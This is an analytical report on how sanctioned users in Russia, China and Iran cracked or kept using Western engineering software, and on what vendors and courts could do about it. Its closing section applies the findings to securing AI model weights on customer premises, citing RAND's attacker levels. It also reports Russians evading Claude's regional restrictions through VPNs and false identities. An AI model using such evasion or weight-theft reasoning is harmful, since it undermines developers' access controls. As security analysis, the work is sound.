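Cracking a protected program takes rare skill, but Li's customers only had to follow his instructions, and a laboratory that buys through a reseller doesn't need a cracker. How hard a licence check is to defeat is therefore a poor guide to how many laboratories can use the software afterwards.

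The skill needed to obtain a program also depends on how common it is. Li could find popular tools on forums, but PRODAS had only about 600 licensed customers, and Ajily's group allegedly had to break into the maker's network to get the current version. Even so, Ajily's catalogue included an earlier version.

These cases probably understate how much software state laboratories crack for themselves. American investigators caught Li because he sold to Americans and travelled to Saipan, and Golestaneh because he was in Turkey. An engineer at a missile institute who cracks a program for his own department has no customers and no reason to travel, so a case against him is very unlikely.

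## Can the vendors use the courts?

Vendors can use the courts in China, at least against commercial firms. Chinese judges have ordered two car-design companies to pay millions of yuan for using Dassault Systèmes' software without a licence. Iranian law doesn't protect programs first released abroad. Russian law still punishes software piracy, but the fines are small, and American copyright owners say they can no longer sue there.

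Once a customer has the whole program and has bypassed its licence check, the vendor can stop the customer only by persuading a court to act. The licence therefore protects the vendor only as far as local courts are willing to enforce it.

### Russia's plan to legalise piracy

On 4 March 2022, eight days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the government was considering legalising some software piracy. According to its anonymous source, a table of support measures circulating among state agencies included one that would have lifted criminal and administrative liability for using unlicensed software from countries that supported sanctions. Mitchell translated the key passages in *Russia to Legalize Software Piracy*.

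Another plan concerned Article 1360 of Russia's Civil Code, which lets the government use an invention, a utility model (a lesser form of patent) or an industrial design without the owner's consent in an emergency. The government must notify the owner and pay reasonable compensation. The plan would have extended the article to computer programs, databases and chip layouts. It would also have dropped compensation for owners from sanctioning countries, according to HotHardware's *Russia Mulls Legalizing Software Piracy As Sanctions Pile Up*.

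Expired licences would have continued without the vendor's agreement, but only for products with no Russian alternative. Tech Newsday's *Russia To Support Software Licensing Policy That Aids Piracy* noted that this would not help with programs that rely on cloud services or online verification. Experts told Kommersant much the same about subscriptions.

The strongest opposition to legalising piracy came from Russian software companies. Their associations wrote to the Ministry of Digital Development that this would instantly make foreign software free, while customers would still have to pay for Russian programs. Maltsev (2022) reported the letter in *Software is not to be pirated in Russia* and, relying on a ministry statement from 11 March, reassured foreign clients that nobody was proposing a law to waive liability.

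But other officials had not dropped the idea. On 14 March a source told Interfax that the Ministry of Industry and Trade wanted to let government agencies and state-owned enterprises use unlicensed software from sanctioning countries without compensating the owners. According to Interfax's *Russian state customers may obtain right to use unlicensed software*, the Digital Ministry said it had not made such a proposal and did not support it. The split is understandable, since one ministry deals with the factories that use engineering software and the other with the companies that write it.

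### What became law

The narrower measure that did take effect, Government Resolution 299 of 6 March 2022, changed what the state pays when it uses property under Article 1360. It covers inventions, utility models and industrial designs, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). Managing IP's *Primer* reported that the government also approved a list of 24 "unfriendly" states and territories. Copyright normally protects a program against copying, so the resolution did not make a cracked copy of CATIA or AutoCAD legal.

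Members of parliament then tried to change copyright law with a bill that reached the State Duma, the lower house, in August 2022. It would have let a Russian licensee ask a court for a compulsory licence if an owner from an unfriendly state had ended the contract for reasons unrelated to any breach by the licensee. Many former Autodesk customers were in this position. Another provision would have opened some works to any applicant, not only former licensees, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected Bill 184016-8 including requirement for compulsory licensing for copyrights*. The bill failed on 12 May 2023.

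IIPA's *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026) describes what happened to the bill next. IIPA, the International Intellectual Property Alliance, lobbies the US government for American film, music, games and publishing companies. After a Russian industry association objected, the bill's sponsor promised an alternative version. A similar bill followed in July 2024, and the Duma rejected it in June 2025. IIPA still says Russia is considering compulsory licensing, but both bills have failed.

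### What a Russian user risks

In January 2026 four deputies from the New People party asked the government to abolish fines for using pirated software from vendors that had left Russia because of sanctions. Their request is good evidence that the offence still existed. According to RIA Novosti (2026), they said that such piracy was already everyday practice and that the fines were largely symbolic. The fine is 30,000 to 40,000 roubles (about $400 to $533 at IIPA's exchange rate) for an organisation and 1,500 to 2,000 roubles for an individual.

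Courts rarely impose even these fines. IIPA reports 224 cases under the relevant article in 2024, of which 116 led to fines totalling 1,643,000 roubles, or about 14,000 roubles per fine. Since the minimum for an organisation is 30,000, fewer than half of the fines can have fallen on organisations, unless judges went below the minimum. The article covers copyright in general, so the number of fines for engineering software must be smaller still.

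Criminal cases have become rarer too. The Interior Ministry registered 423 copyright crimes in 2020, 317 in 2021 and none in 2022, after which it stopped publishing the figures. In June 2024 Russia quintupled the minimum value of infringement for criminal liability. A few copies of an expensive simulation package might still exceed the new threshold, but IIPA says that authorities have suspended nearly all criminal action against piracy since the invasion. IIPA has an interest in portraying Russia as lawless, because it wants Washington to keep the country on a watch list. But the case numbers are official Russian statistics, and the deputies, who wanted the opposite outcome, agreed that the fines weren't working.

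It is harder to tell what would happen if a vendor sued. IIPA says that American owners' ability to bring civil cases has "completely ceased", but it doesn't say how much of this is due to Russian courts and how much to the owners' departure. Maltsev wrote in 2022 that foreign owners had the same legal protection as Russian ones, but that year a Russian court dismissed a British owner's copyright claim as an abuse of law because Britain had imposed sanctions. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, pointed out that the decree the court cited concerned currency and securities, not copyright. The owner appealed, so the decision is weak evidence of how Russian courts generally rule.

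Even a licensed customer in Russia may lawfully withhold payment. A presidential decree of May 2022 requires Russians to pay software owners from "unfriendly" countries in roubles, into a special account. The owner can't move the money abroad without government permission, and the customer doesn't have to pay until the owner accepts this arrangement.

Russian cinemas are an example of how the authorities treat piracy when the copyright owner has left the market. They first showed unlicensed American films as "private club" events, but by August 2023 most chains were advertising them alongside legal screenings, although copyright law had not changed to permit this. If the authorities tolerate openly advertised screenings of *Barbie*, a design bureau using AutoCAD on a revoked licence has little reason to fear enforcement.

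### Foreign programs in Iranian law

Iran's law on computer programs grants exclusive economic rights for 30 years. But it protects a program only if the developer first produced and distributed it in Iran, according to *Computer Software Authors Act*, a summary by AGIP, an intellectual-property firm based in Jordan. Article 22 of the general copyright act of 1970, reproduced in Pars Times' *IRAN*, similarly protects an author's financial rights only if the work first appeared in Iran and had not appeared in any other country.

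American and European vendors don't release their programs first in Iran, and sanctions would keep most of them from doing so. So an Iranian engineer who uses a cracked copy of a Western simulation program probably isn't breaking Iranian copyright law, although the vendor's licence and American law both forbid it.

A treaty could have filled this gap. Members of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright agreement, protect works from one another's countries. Iran isn't a member, and the Iranian law firm Nami Associates says in Legal 500's *Iran* (2025) that this limits foreign owners' ability to enforce their rights. Iran has joined other agreements:

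- the Paris Convention, which covers patents, trade marks and designs, in 1959
- the Locarno Agreement on classifying industrial designs, which IP-Coster's *Intellectual property protection in Iran* lists
- the UPOV Convention on plant varieties

None of them protects the copyright in a program. A vendor might be able to sue a dealer for misusing its trade mark, but that wouldn't stop an engineer from running a pirated copy.

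Iranian law does protect Iranian developers, and anyone who infringes a registered Iranian program faces 91 days to six months in prison and a fine. Dongle Labs, which allegedly sold ways to bypass software protection, could therefore have been prosecuted in Iran for cracking an Iranian program, but probably not an American one.

Iranian officials have criticised the country's weak copyright system for harming Iranian businesses. Abolhassan Firouzabadi, who headed the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, urged the judiciary to create a framework for enforcing copyright and protecting developers' work, according to Stones Law's *Iran new copyright law to be submitted to parliament*. He warned that a substantial part of the economy would otherwise suffer. The Russian software associations make a similar argument. However, Iran was still outside the Berne Convention in September 2025.

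### Vendors that won in China

China is a much better place to sue. In 2018 the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court ordered TJ Innova, a car-engineering company, to pay Dassault Systèmes 15.05 million yuan, or about $2.2 million. The award was the court's largest since it opened in late 2014, according to China Daily's *Record Damages for French Firm* (2018). Dassault had noticed TJ Innova advertising for technicians skilled in CATIA, according to China Daily's *Record damages awarded in landmark Shanghai software case* (2018). A vendor can spot such advertisements even if the program never connects to the internet.

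In a later case, Dassault accused IAT, a Beijing car-design company, of using CATIA without permission. To establish the facts, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ordered an inspection of 54 of the 343 computers in IAT's offices. Of these, 42 were running virtual desktop software, which can show the user a different working environment from the one on the machine. Inspectors found no professional design software on those 42 computers, although the departments they inspected designed cars. The court concluded that IAT had obstructed the inspection, according to the legal blog China IP Law Update.

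The court then estimated the number of copies from seven computers in a normal state, three of which had CATIA. It applied that share to 338 computers, added one copy from the computer room and subtracted 43 genuine copies that IAT might have installed in Beijing:

$$\frac{3}{7} \times 338 + 1 \approx 146, \qquad 146 - 43 = 103$$

Seven computers are a tiny sample, and the true number could have been much lower or higher. The court accepted this uncertainty because IAT had hidden the evidence. In April 2023 it awarded Dassault the full 20 million yuan it had asked for, plus 80,500 yuan in expenses. That is about 194,000 yuan ($28,000) per copy, compared with a maximum Russian fine of about $533 for an organisation. Damages and fines serve different purposes, but both affect what a user expects to lose. IAT appealed, so the award was not yet in force when the court announced it.

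Foreign vendors can win comparable sums in some Chinese courts and in Western ones. In December 2025 the Superior Court of Québec awarded Dassault's SolidWorks business over C$1.8 million in a piracy case, according to its lawyers at Gowling WLG. But the same French vendor won both Chinese cases, over the same program and against private car-design firms. These two cases don't show how often vendors lose, or whether an American company would do as well during a trade dispute.

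The vendors may care more about future sales than damages. BSA, which worked on the IAT case for Dassault, said its lawyers were negotiating a settlement that would lead to "legalization sales", meaning the infringer buys licences. IAT was already a customer, with 48 genuine copies.

This approach wouldn't work against a military university on the Entity List, because an American vendor that won would need a government licence before it could sell the loser anything. A Chinese judge is also much less likely to send inspectors into a missile institute than into a car-design office. The defence laboratories that bought American software through resellers therefore have much less to fear from Chinese courts than IAT did.

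### What foreign judgments and prosecutors can reach

A vendor could sue at home instead, but a foreign judgment mainly hurts defendants with property or customers abroad. Richardson and Aarne thought Huawei would avoid cracked tools because it sells in many countries. The Dukhov institute, which works on Russian nuclear munitions, presumably has no export business that a Western court could seize.

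Legal action has failed to shut down two pirate libraries, Sci-Hub and Z-Library, even though both have to be publicly visible to be useful. American courts ruled against Sci-Hub, which distributes scientific articles, in 2015 and 2017, and ordered the registries that manage American internet domains to suspend its addresses. Sci-Hub moved to addresses under other countries' domains and claims to hold more than 88 million articles. In November 2022 the Justice Department seized the domains of Z-Library, a network of some 244 sites, and Argentina arrested two Russians whom prosecutors accuse of running it. Z-Library is still operating, according to IIPA. A cracked program on an offline workstation is harder to find than either site and doesn't depend on an American company to keep working.

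Prosecutors have had more success against people who leave their home countries. The two Russians in the Z-Library case were arrested in Argentina, Nima Golestaneh in Turkey, and Xiang Li, who ran Crack99, on Saipan. Ajily and Rezakhah, the other two Iranians charged over the theft from Arrow Tech, remained out of reach in Iran. The Treasury can also freeze property under American control, but this only affects dealers who have such property.

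Authorities can most easily penalise the vendor itself. Cadence paid more than $140 million because its Chinese subsidiary had supplied a military university, but the settlements imposed no penalty on the university. Dutch authorities could likewise act against IGA's Dutch partner, without Russia's help, if it supplied Dassault's software to Russian customers after the EU ban. Such penalties give companies a reason to check their customers, which could block purchases through intermediaries, but they don't stop people in Russia, China or Iran from using working copies they already have.

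### Does the state's attitude matter more than the lock?

Dassault sells broadly the same program, CATIA, everywhere, which allows a rough comparison between the three countries. A Chinese car-design firm that bypasses the licence check risks paying tens of thousands of dollars per copy. A Russian firm that does the same risks a fine of a few hundred dollars, and an Iranian one probably breaks no local copyright law. The difference comes from the courts, not the strength of the check.

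It is less clear that tougher courts reduce piracy. BSA's piracy rates for China and Russia were close in 2017, when foreign owners could still win cases in Russian courts. In 2018 publishers obtained a Russian order to block Sci-Hub's main address. Both countries had high piracy rates even though foreign owners had some access to their courts, probably because a vendor can sue only a few of the users it suspects.

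The lock matters more when the program depends on the vendor's servers, because the government can decide whether users get into trouble for running a program but can't restore their access to those servers. Autodesk began blocking Russian accounts on its cloud service BIM 360 in July 2024. The proposals of 2022 would not have prevented this, since the service would have remained unavailable even if a Moscow court had declared every blocked user a lawful licensee.

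Russia has also kept some legal protection for foreign owners. It kept the piracy offences, rejected two bills on compulsory licences and left in place a ban on selling tools that defeat software protection. These decisions suit Russian software companies, which lose sales when Western programs are free. For a Western vendor, the result is nearly the same as if piracy were legal, but a Russian company using pirated software still has to consider that the authorities could start enforcing the law again.

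## What did users lose when the vendors cut them off?

Users lost most when their work was stored on the vendor's servers. In July 2024 Russian construction companies lost access to building models in Autodesk's cloud, and cracked software could not restore them. Companies that had the whole program installed on their own computers mostly kept working, but without updates or support. That loss grows slowly, and most accounts of it come from people who sell replacement software or advice on switching.

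### Building models in Autodesk's cloud

Autodesk's BIM 360 is an online service where architects, engineers and builders share a project's building model and documents. Russian developers reached it through VPNs and foreign licences until Autodesk began blocking their accounts. Sources among the developers told RBC, a Russian business news outlet, that some companies could no longer open the models they kept in the cloud, according to www1.ru.

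www1.ru described the documents as lost forever, which goes further than RBC's sources did. They reported a loss of access. According to www1.ru, Autodesk could then either erase the data and leave the accounts in place or delete whole accounts, but it gave no example of either. It also warned of late handovers and millions in damages for companies that kept technical documents only in BIM 360, without naming a delayed building. A company with copies on its own disks would have lost a convenient way of working and little else.

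The developers had some warning, because Autodesk's ban on Russian use had taken effect on 20 March 2024, almost four months earlier. But a company that had bought its licence through Kazakhstan couldn't ask Autodesk for more time without revealing that it was in Russia.

### Microsoft's slower cutoff

Microsoft's Russian corporate customers had bought their subscriptions openly. In March 2024 Microsoft wrote to them that after 20 March they would lose access to its products and "any data stored in them", according to Data Center Dynamics. The products included the Azure cloud platform, the OneDrive file store and the analysis tool Power BI. Softline, a Russian distributor of Microsoft's products, negotiated a delay and said that Amazon and Google would soon suspend their services too.

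The disconnections began on the evening of 16 May, eight weeks after the original date. Softline said Microsoft was cutting off customers in batches of five to ten, according to Interfax's *Microsoft starts rolling disconnection of its cloud products in Russia* (2024).

The Record reported that Softline had used the time to urge companies to back up their data and move to Russian services such as Yandex 360. It also recommended its own product, Softline Universe, so it gained from a sense of urgency. The advice was still sound, because a company that followed it lost a service but kept its files. Softline didn't say how many customers had moved in time.

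The same cutoff affected software on customers' own machines differently. Softline expected Microsoft to stop delivering security updates for SQL Server, a database program that companies install themselves. An installed database still works without updates, so those customers could keep using it, but the number of unrepaired flaws would grow.

Foreign services were still tightening their limits in September 2026. Russian programmers reported lower download limits and unstable access to online stores of ready-made software components, according to The Moscow Times' *Российских разработчиков выгоняют из зарубежных хранилищ данных* (2026), which cited the newspaper Kommersant. This could slow work on Russian replacements for Western engineering software, because the companies that write them use such components too.

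### A block that took minutes to undo

In April 2024, three months before the BIM 360 blocking, Autodesk tried to stop AutoCAD from running in Russia. The Russian technology news site CNews reported on 19 April that the block had disabled even pirated copies. The headline, listed on CNews' *Autodesk AutoCAD* page, also advertised a fix. By June, CNews' *Российские САПР закупаются впустую* (2024) was reporting that users could get round the block in a couple of minutes.

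A month before the block, Mikhail Bocharov of the Russian developer CSoft Development told RBC that Autodesk's programs contact the company's server and sometimes ask for internet access, for example to confirm the licence, even when a firm works locally (*Autodesk запретила российским компаниям использовать свой софт*, 2024). The server could have refused a pirated copy that still made this contact. If so, a vendor can switch off some cracked copies, but only until somebody alters them again.

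Autodesk therefore had very different results with AutoCAD and BIM 360 within a few months. AutoCAD was on users' disks, so they only had to get past Autodesk's refusal. The BIM 360 models were on Autodesk's servers, and in July CNews reported that there was no solution yet.

Some companies even gained from the withdrawal. Alexey Belsky, founder of the engineering company Uralenergotel, said in Kommersant's *Инженеров обеспечили «пираты»* (2025) that, in effect, nobody had to pay for AutoCAD any more. He recalled that Autodesk and other Western vendors used to phone when they suspected unlicensed use.

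### What old versions cost

An old program can stop working when the software around it changes. In February 2025, CNews reported that people with AutoCAD 2022 couldn't install the 24H2 update to Windows 11, and that AutoCAD stopped working after the update. AutoCAD 2022 was the current version when Autodesk left Russia, so many Russian firms probably have nothing newer. Users in other countries had the same problem, but they could buy a later version. A Russian company without a workaround had to put off the Windows update, and Microsoft stops fixing old versions of Windows after a few years.

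File formats cause a similar problem, because CAD programs often can't open a design saved in a newer version. A Russian plant therefore has trouble if its partners abroad keep upgrading. Plants that all stopped at the 2021 or 2022 version can still exchange files with one another, so the freeze causes less trouble inside Russia than in joint projects with foreign companies.

The evidence on security consists mostly of warnings. Konstantin Smirnov of Korus Consulting, which sells replacement systems, said in the company's *«Импортозамещение — это не по любви, а по регуляторике»* (2025) that running foreign enterprise software without updates was becoming riskier and less worthwhile. The same source describes how companies cope. Yaroslav Bozhenkov, an analyst at the IT company IBS, said that large companies were limiting the part of their network in which an old system could run safely. Smaller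 ones could use "unaffiliated accounts", which don't reveal the company behind them. Sergei Polunin of the security company Gazinformservice said that companies had found quite a few ways to extend support and updates for Western programs. Some software that seems to have stopped getting updates may therefore still be getting them.

At the start of 2026 a Russian developer, NKK Mashinostroenie, estimated that pirated foreign programs still made up 70% of the CAD market, according to Vedomosti's *Исследование: системы проектирования еще не импортозамещены* (2026). In 2022 Elena Semenovskaya, a Russia analyst at the research firm IDC, had called reliance on piracy and outdated copies "a dead-end and not sustainable" in the Bloomberg News report *Russian Industry Faces Code Crisis as Critical Software Pulled* (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). The practice has lasted longer than her words suggest, but she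 may still be right that it holds Russian industry back. Nobody in these reports has measured by how much.

Ageing software is a bigger risk for factories than for design offices. Sergey Dunaev of the steelmaker Severstal told Bloomberg that some steel products must be accurate to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, and that small deviations can make them worthless. He also worried that a software crash could damage equipment whose spare parts were expensive and hard to find, and proposed that companies share a database of spares. Russian steel output had fallen by 25–30% since the invasion, but lost export markets could explain so fast a fall without any software failure.

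### Malware in cracked copies

Autodesk warns that cracked copies of its software expose users to malware and may work incorrectly or fail completely. It has an obvious interest in saying so and gives no infection rate, but the malware risk is plausible because anyone who installs a cracked program runs code that a stranger has altered. Cosburn Wedderburn, the NASA engineer, loaded cracked programs he bought from Crack99 onto a NASA network, where malware in one of them could have spread beyond his own computer.

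www1.ru has also run a headline about Russians catching spyware disguised as programs whose makers had left the country. It doesn't mention engineering software, but the departure of the vendors does give criminals more people to trick, because engineers who once downloaded AutoCAD from Autodesk now have to look elsewhere.

### Drawing programs and the habits around them

Russian products have come closest to Western ones in ordinary drawing. Renat Lashin, who heads an association of Russian software producers, told RBC that most of them are fully compatible with AutoCAD's drawing files and have similar commands and a similar interface. Bocharov went further and called Russian programs functionally equal to foreign ones. Both men speak for sellers, but a Russian reseller that admits the weaknesses of other products says CAD and BIM have many mature programs, and that customers now compare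 costs more than functions (CNews' *«Системный софт»: рынок инженерного ПО в России вырос на 20%* (2026)).

Engineers with simple needs also have free programs that no vendor can withdraw. The first stable version of FreeCAD came out in November 2024 after 23 years of development. CNews' *Бесплатный «убийца» AutoCAD выложен в открытый доступ* (October 2026) described another open-source rival to AutoCAD, Open CAD Studio.

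Moving to new software involves more than opening the old drawings. Ivan Andrievsky, who chairs the board of the engineering company 2K, told Kommersant that Autodesk had been building libraries of ready-made parts and assemblies since the early 1990s and that nothing very good had replaced them. He also thought Russian vendors charged too much and could cut their prices to a third. Svetlana Vodyanova of the consultancy J'son & Partners said in Kommersant's *Проектировать — не строить* (2026) that a company also has to transfer its data and libraries, retrain its staff and connect the new programs to one another while its projects run to tight deadlines.

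Some firms buy the Russian program but don't use it. Nikolai Flyagin, a department head at Softline, said that regulators require a building model when they review a project but don't always check that builders use it on site. ComNews' *Около 90% рабочих мест в строительной отрасли оснащены зарубежным ПО* (2026) reports that foreign software remains on about 90% of workplaces in construction, mainly because it is difficult to move engineers off the program they know.

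### The gap in simulation

Replacing simulation software is harder, because the old program does calculations that the new one can't. A centre run by Stan, Russia's largest maker of computer-controlled machine tools, compared Russian and foreign software for its industry and found 16 functions in which the Russian products were missing or far behind. CNews' *У российского ПО для станкостроения нашлось 16 «белых пятен»* (2026) listed them:

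| Foreign software | Functions with a gap | How closely Russian products match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ansys LS-Dyna, for simulating how metal takes shape in a press | 5 | No product for two; 40–70% for three |
| Siemens Tecnomatix Plant Simulation, for modelling a production line | 5 | No more than 40% |
| Siemens Teamcenter, for managing product costs | 3 | No more than 40% |
| Cortona3D, RAM Commander and Oracle EAM, for maintenance and reliability | 3 | Under 40% for two; 40–70% for one |

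By this count, 12 of the 16 functions have no Russian product or one that does less than about half the job. One of the better-served functions, though still only partly matched, is calculating how far a press should bend metal. The part springs back slightly once the press opens, so the punch has to bend it too far by exactly the right amount. Three Russian products can calculate that amount, including one from the nuclear weapons centre VNIIEF. A plant whose program calculates it less accurately probably has to make more trial parts, which costs money but doesn't stop production.

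The centre's percentages are judgements, and CNews doesn't explain how they were scored. Stan also develops replacement software, so it benefits when officials notice the gaps. The list covers only machine-tool building and leaves out the crash and impact calculations for which LS-Dyna is best known.

The consultancy Triada Partners expected Russian simulation software and EDA to match foreign products between 2029 and 2033, according to CNews' *Только 15% компаний в российской промышленности используют отечественные системы автоматизированного проектирования* (2026). Software for designing aircraft and spacecraft parts from layered fibre composites may take longest, as Vedomosti reported that it is the hardest to replace.

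### Why firms froze systems that worked

Large companies have connected their foreign programs to one another over many years. Sergei Zaborov, managing partner of Triada Partners, said they can't abandon these programs all at once without risking a halt to critical processes. Companies tend to start new projects on Russian platforms and move the old systems in stages. Andrei Seravkin of Nanosoft said in an interview republished by Russoft that passing a design between different makers' programs through a neutral file format usually introduces errors, which is serious for parts with tight tolerances. Replacing one program in a chain can therefore make the whole chain worse, even if the new program is good.

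### Designers without the internet

The most visible change in working habits is that many companies now keep their designers off the internet. Seravkin explained that Western vendors had shown they could instantly take away both a tool a customer had paid for and the data made with it. He said that, for security reasons, state-owned companies can't fully use cloud software. He thought they would accept it for viewing and approving drawings during construction, but not for design.

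Seravkin's company sells software that customers install themselves, so it benefits when they distrust the cloud. But the loss of the BIM 360 models gives customers good reason for that distrust.

Isolation also rules out much of what Western vendors now sell. Autodesk says on its licence activation support page that its software can't verify a licence if the network blocks the company's servers. An isolated design office can run an old perpetual licence, an altered copy or a Russian program, but an ordinary Autodesk subscription would stop working after a month. Customers cut off by vendors have a reason to disconnect, because the switch to subscriptions gave vendors more control over customers with an internet connection.

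### Would selling chip-design tools only through the cloud work?

If vendors can protect engineering software only by keeping it on their own servers, EDA companies could stop distributing copies. Synopsys or Cadence would run its tools on its own computers, check each customer's identity before opening an account, and send back only the results. Users would have no copies to crack, and Huawei, SMIC and Mikron couldn't have gone on downloading Cadence's programs after the United States restricted them.

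Identity checks are the weak part of running the tools in the cloud. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied a military university for five years under an invented name, and several of its employees knew who the customer was. Cloud access wouldn't have made them report it. A shell company with real staff and a real address can also fool an honest sales team. Autodesk had the same problem with its Kazakh and Kyrgyz licences, even though the service already ran in the cloud.

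The best recent test involves a different kind of service, the AI model Claude. Its American developer, Anthropic, doesn't offer it in Russia, but Russians used it with VPNs, foreign phone numbers and help from third parties, according to iGuides, a Russian technology site. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a selfie with their passport. In May several hundred people in Russia, many of them programmers, lost their accounts, according to a report by the Telegram channel Baza cited in Russian Business' *ИИ-сервис Claude массово блокирует аккаунты россиян*. Anthropic refunded unused subscriptions, iGuides reported, but the users couldn't recover their accounts or data.

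Others still had access months later. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported a new round of account blocks from 1 October. One blocked user said he had paid $200 a month for more than a year. If so, he kept his access through both the passport checks and the blocks in May.

Buyers can therefore still use false identities and intermediaries to get cloud software, but these methods are less useful than they are for installed software. A shell company can pass on an installed program permanently, but it can pass on access to a cloud account only until the vendor discovers the real user, who may then lose stored designs as well. When Cadence stopped supplying the university in September 2020, nothing forced the university to stop using the software it already had, whereas its access to a cloud service would have ended that day.

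It is harder to judge how soon a vendor would find out. An EDA contract involves more contact between the two companies than a $200 subscription, so the vendor has more chances to notice a false name. The contract is also worth far more, which gives the sales staff a stronger reason to ignore one. The vendor's servers could record where users connect from and what they design, which would help if somebody outside the sales team examined the records.

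A bigger objection is that a cloud-only rule would harm honest customers. Chip designers would have to keep their most valuable secrets on an American company's computers, and Chinese companies learned from the six-week ban of 2025 how suddenly Washington can cut them off. Many would probably turn to Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean. Synopsys managers say that customers the company could no longer serve have typically done so. Factories would also have to let the vendor hold their process design kits. The rule would also do nothing about copies already installed, including those covered by the ten-year licences that Huawei reportedly bought in 2019.

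Cloud-only delivery therefore makes most sense for new tools with no good Chinese equivalent, where customers have less choice and old copies are least useful.

### The controls compared

| Form of control | What it relied on | What happened | What users still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage for projects (BIM 360) | Autodesk's servers and accounts | Russian firms got in through VPNs and foreign licences until Autodesk blocked them in July 2024 | The service, and any models they hadn't copied |
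| Cloud subscriptions (Microsoft) | Microsoft's servers | Microsoft gave notice in March 2024 and began disconnecting customers in May | The services, and any data they hadn't backed up |
| Online check by an installed program (AutoCAD) | Contact between the program and Autodesk | The block of April 2024 stopped even pirated copies, but users soon got round it | Updates and support |
| Perpetual licence with a local key (Siemens PLM) | A file on the customer's computer | The software kept running, according to a reseller's employee | New versions and replacement keys |
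| Refusal of updates (AutoCAD 2022) | Changes in the software around the program | Users kept the old version, which clashed with a Windows update in 2025 | A supported version that works with current systems |
| Refusal of updates (EDA tools in China, 2025) | Factories' changing process design kits | Installed copies kept working during the six-week ban | Patches and technical support |
| Identity checks on a cloud account (Claude) | Anthropic's ability to recognise Russian users | Some Russians used the service for over a year before losing their accounts | Prompts, code and other work stored in the accounts |

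## What does this record say about AI model weights that run on a customer's machines?

Ordinary licence checks would probably not stop a determined government from copying a closed AI model, since private crackers have defeated them on engineering software for years. But the companies that now install closed models on customers' premises also use hardware protection, and the cases from Russia, China and Iran involved almost nothing like it. The nearest equivalent is the dongle that unlocked Arrow Tech's PRODAS, and nobody has established whether the Iranian hackers got past it.

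### Who offers closed models on site

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to work out the next piece of text. Anyone with the weights in readable form and a program that does this arithmetic can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, but developers of closed models keep them secret and normally sell access through their own servers or a cloud company's. This lets them cut off a customer, as Autodesk did to Russian builders who used BIM 360.

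Some customers can't use such a service. Turkish banks must keep their systems and data in Turkey, an Akbank executive said in Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Chip makers may not want their designs to leave their premises, according to DonanımHaber's *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek*.

On 2 December 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that these customers could run Anthropic's Claude inside their own data centres for the first time (Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). The service, AWS AI Factories, also offers models from OpenAI, another American developer (Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities*, 2026). The customer provides the space, electricity and cooling, and AWS installs and runs the servers, but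 the site keeps a link to the vendor. Anthropic's diagram of the system shows the model and its automated safety checks running on site, while management and software updates go through an AWS cloud region (HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始*).

Google will go further and put its Gemini models on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Cirrascale, a cloud company that sells this service, offers both connected and air-gapped versions. In a news report, *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, Driggers of Cirrascale says that either his company or the customer owns the hardware and that the installation is "completely outside of Google". He was contrasting his product with rivals' and had a reason to stress the difference.

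| Service | Models | Who owns or runs the hardware | Link to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AI Factories | Claude and OpenAI's models | AWS runs it | Management and updates through an AWS region |
| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Gemini | Google manages it | Connected to Google |
| Gemini through Cirrascale, air-gapped | Gemini | Cirrascale or the customer owns it | None |

In May 2026, GitLab, which sells tools for programmers, told customers on fully isolated networks that open models were their "only viable path" (GitLab, 2026). Google's offer makes this too strong as a general claim, but GitLab was advising users of its own product.

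The vendors describe the protection of customers' data more fully than the protection of the weights. Amazon says its Nitro v7 hardware gives "Zero Operator Access", meaning that staff who run the servers can't see what customers type or what Claude answers. The hardware probably guards the weights too, since Amazon also says that AWS meets the security requirements Anthropic set, and UA.News' *AWS to enable Claude in customer data centers* relays a TechCrunch report that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. NVIDIA is more explicit about Google's service, which uses its chips. It says that its confidential computing lets the model's owner prevent unauthorised access or tampering, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

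### RAND's ranking of attackers

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. The usual framework comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND ranked attackers by capability. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could manage each. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

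The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. According to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a developer at SL1 can stop amateurs. SL3 is meant to protect against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a nation state has made a priority target.

Later work has concentrated on the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn it into requirements, with the modest stated aim of a posture that "could plausibly thwart" the best-equipped states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built facility for running trained models at SL5. The facility uses one-way data links, and its operators have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

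AWS puts its equipment in the customer's data centre, manages it from outside and adds new Claude models as they come out. Each of these practices is convenient for the customer but conflicts with some part of the RAND design.

Attacks that only states can carry out today may become possible for attackers with fewer resources. In a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, published by IFP, members of the original RAND team warn that AI models will increasingly help such attackers.

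### The argument from precedent

If a developer protected its weights the way Siemens protects Solid Edge, with a program that looks for a valid licence file before it loads the model, the customer could bypass it like any other local check. Xiang Li's suppliers bypassed the checks in thousands of commercial programs without any known government help. A state has more money and better engineers, and if it lacks the skill it can hire someone like Mohammed Rezakhah, the alleged cracker behind Dongle Labs. The check would stop careless employees and small-time criminals, but those are the threats that concern the developer least.

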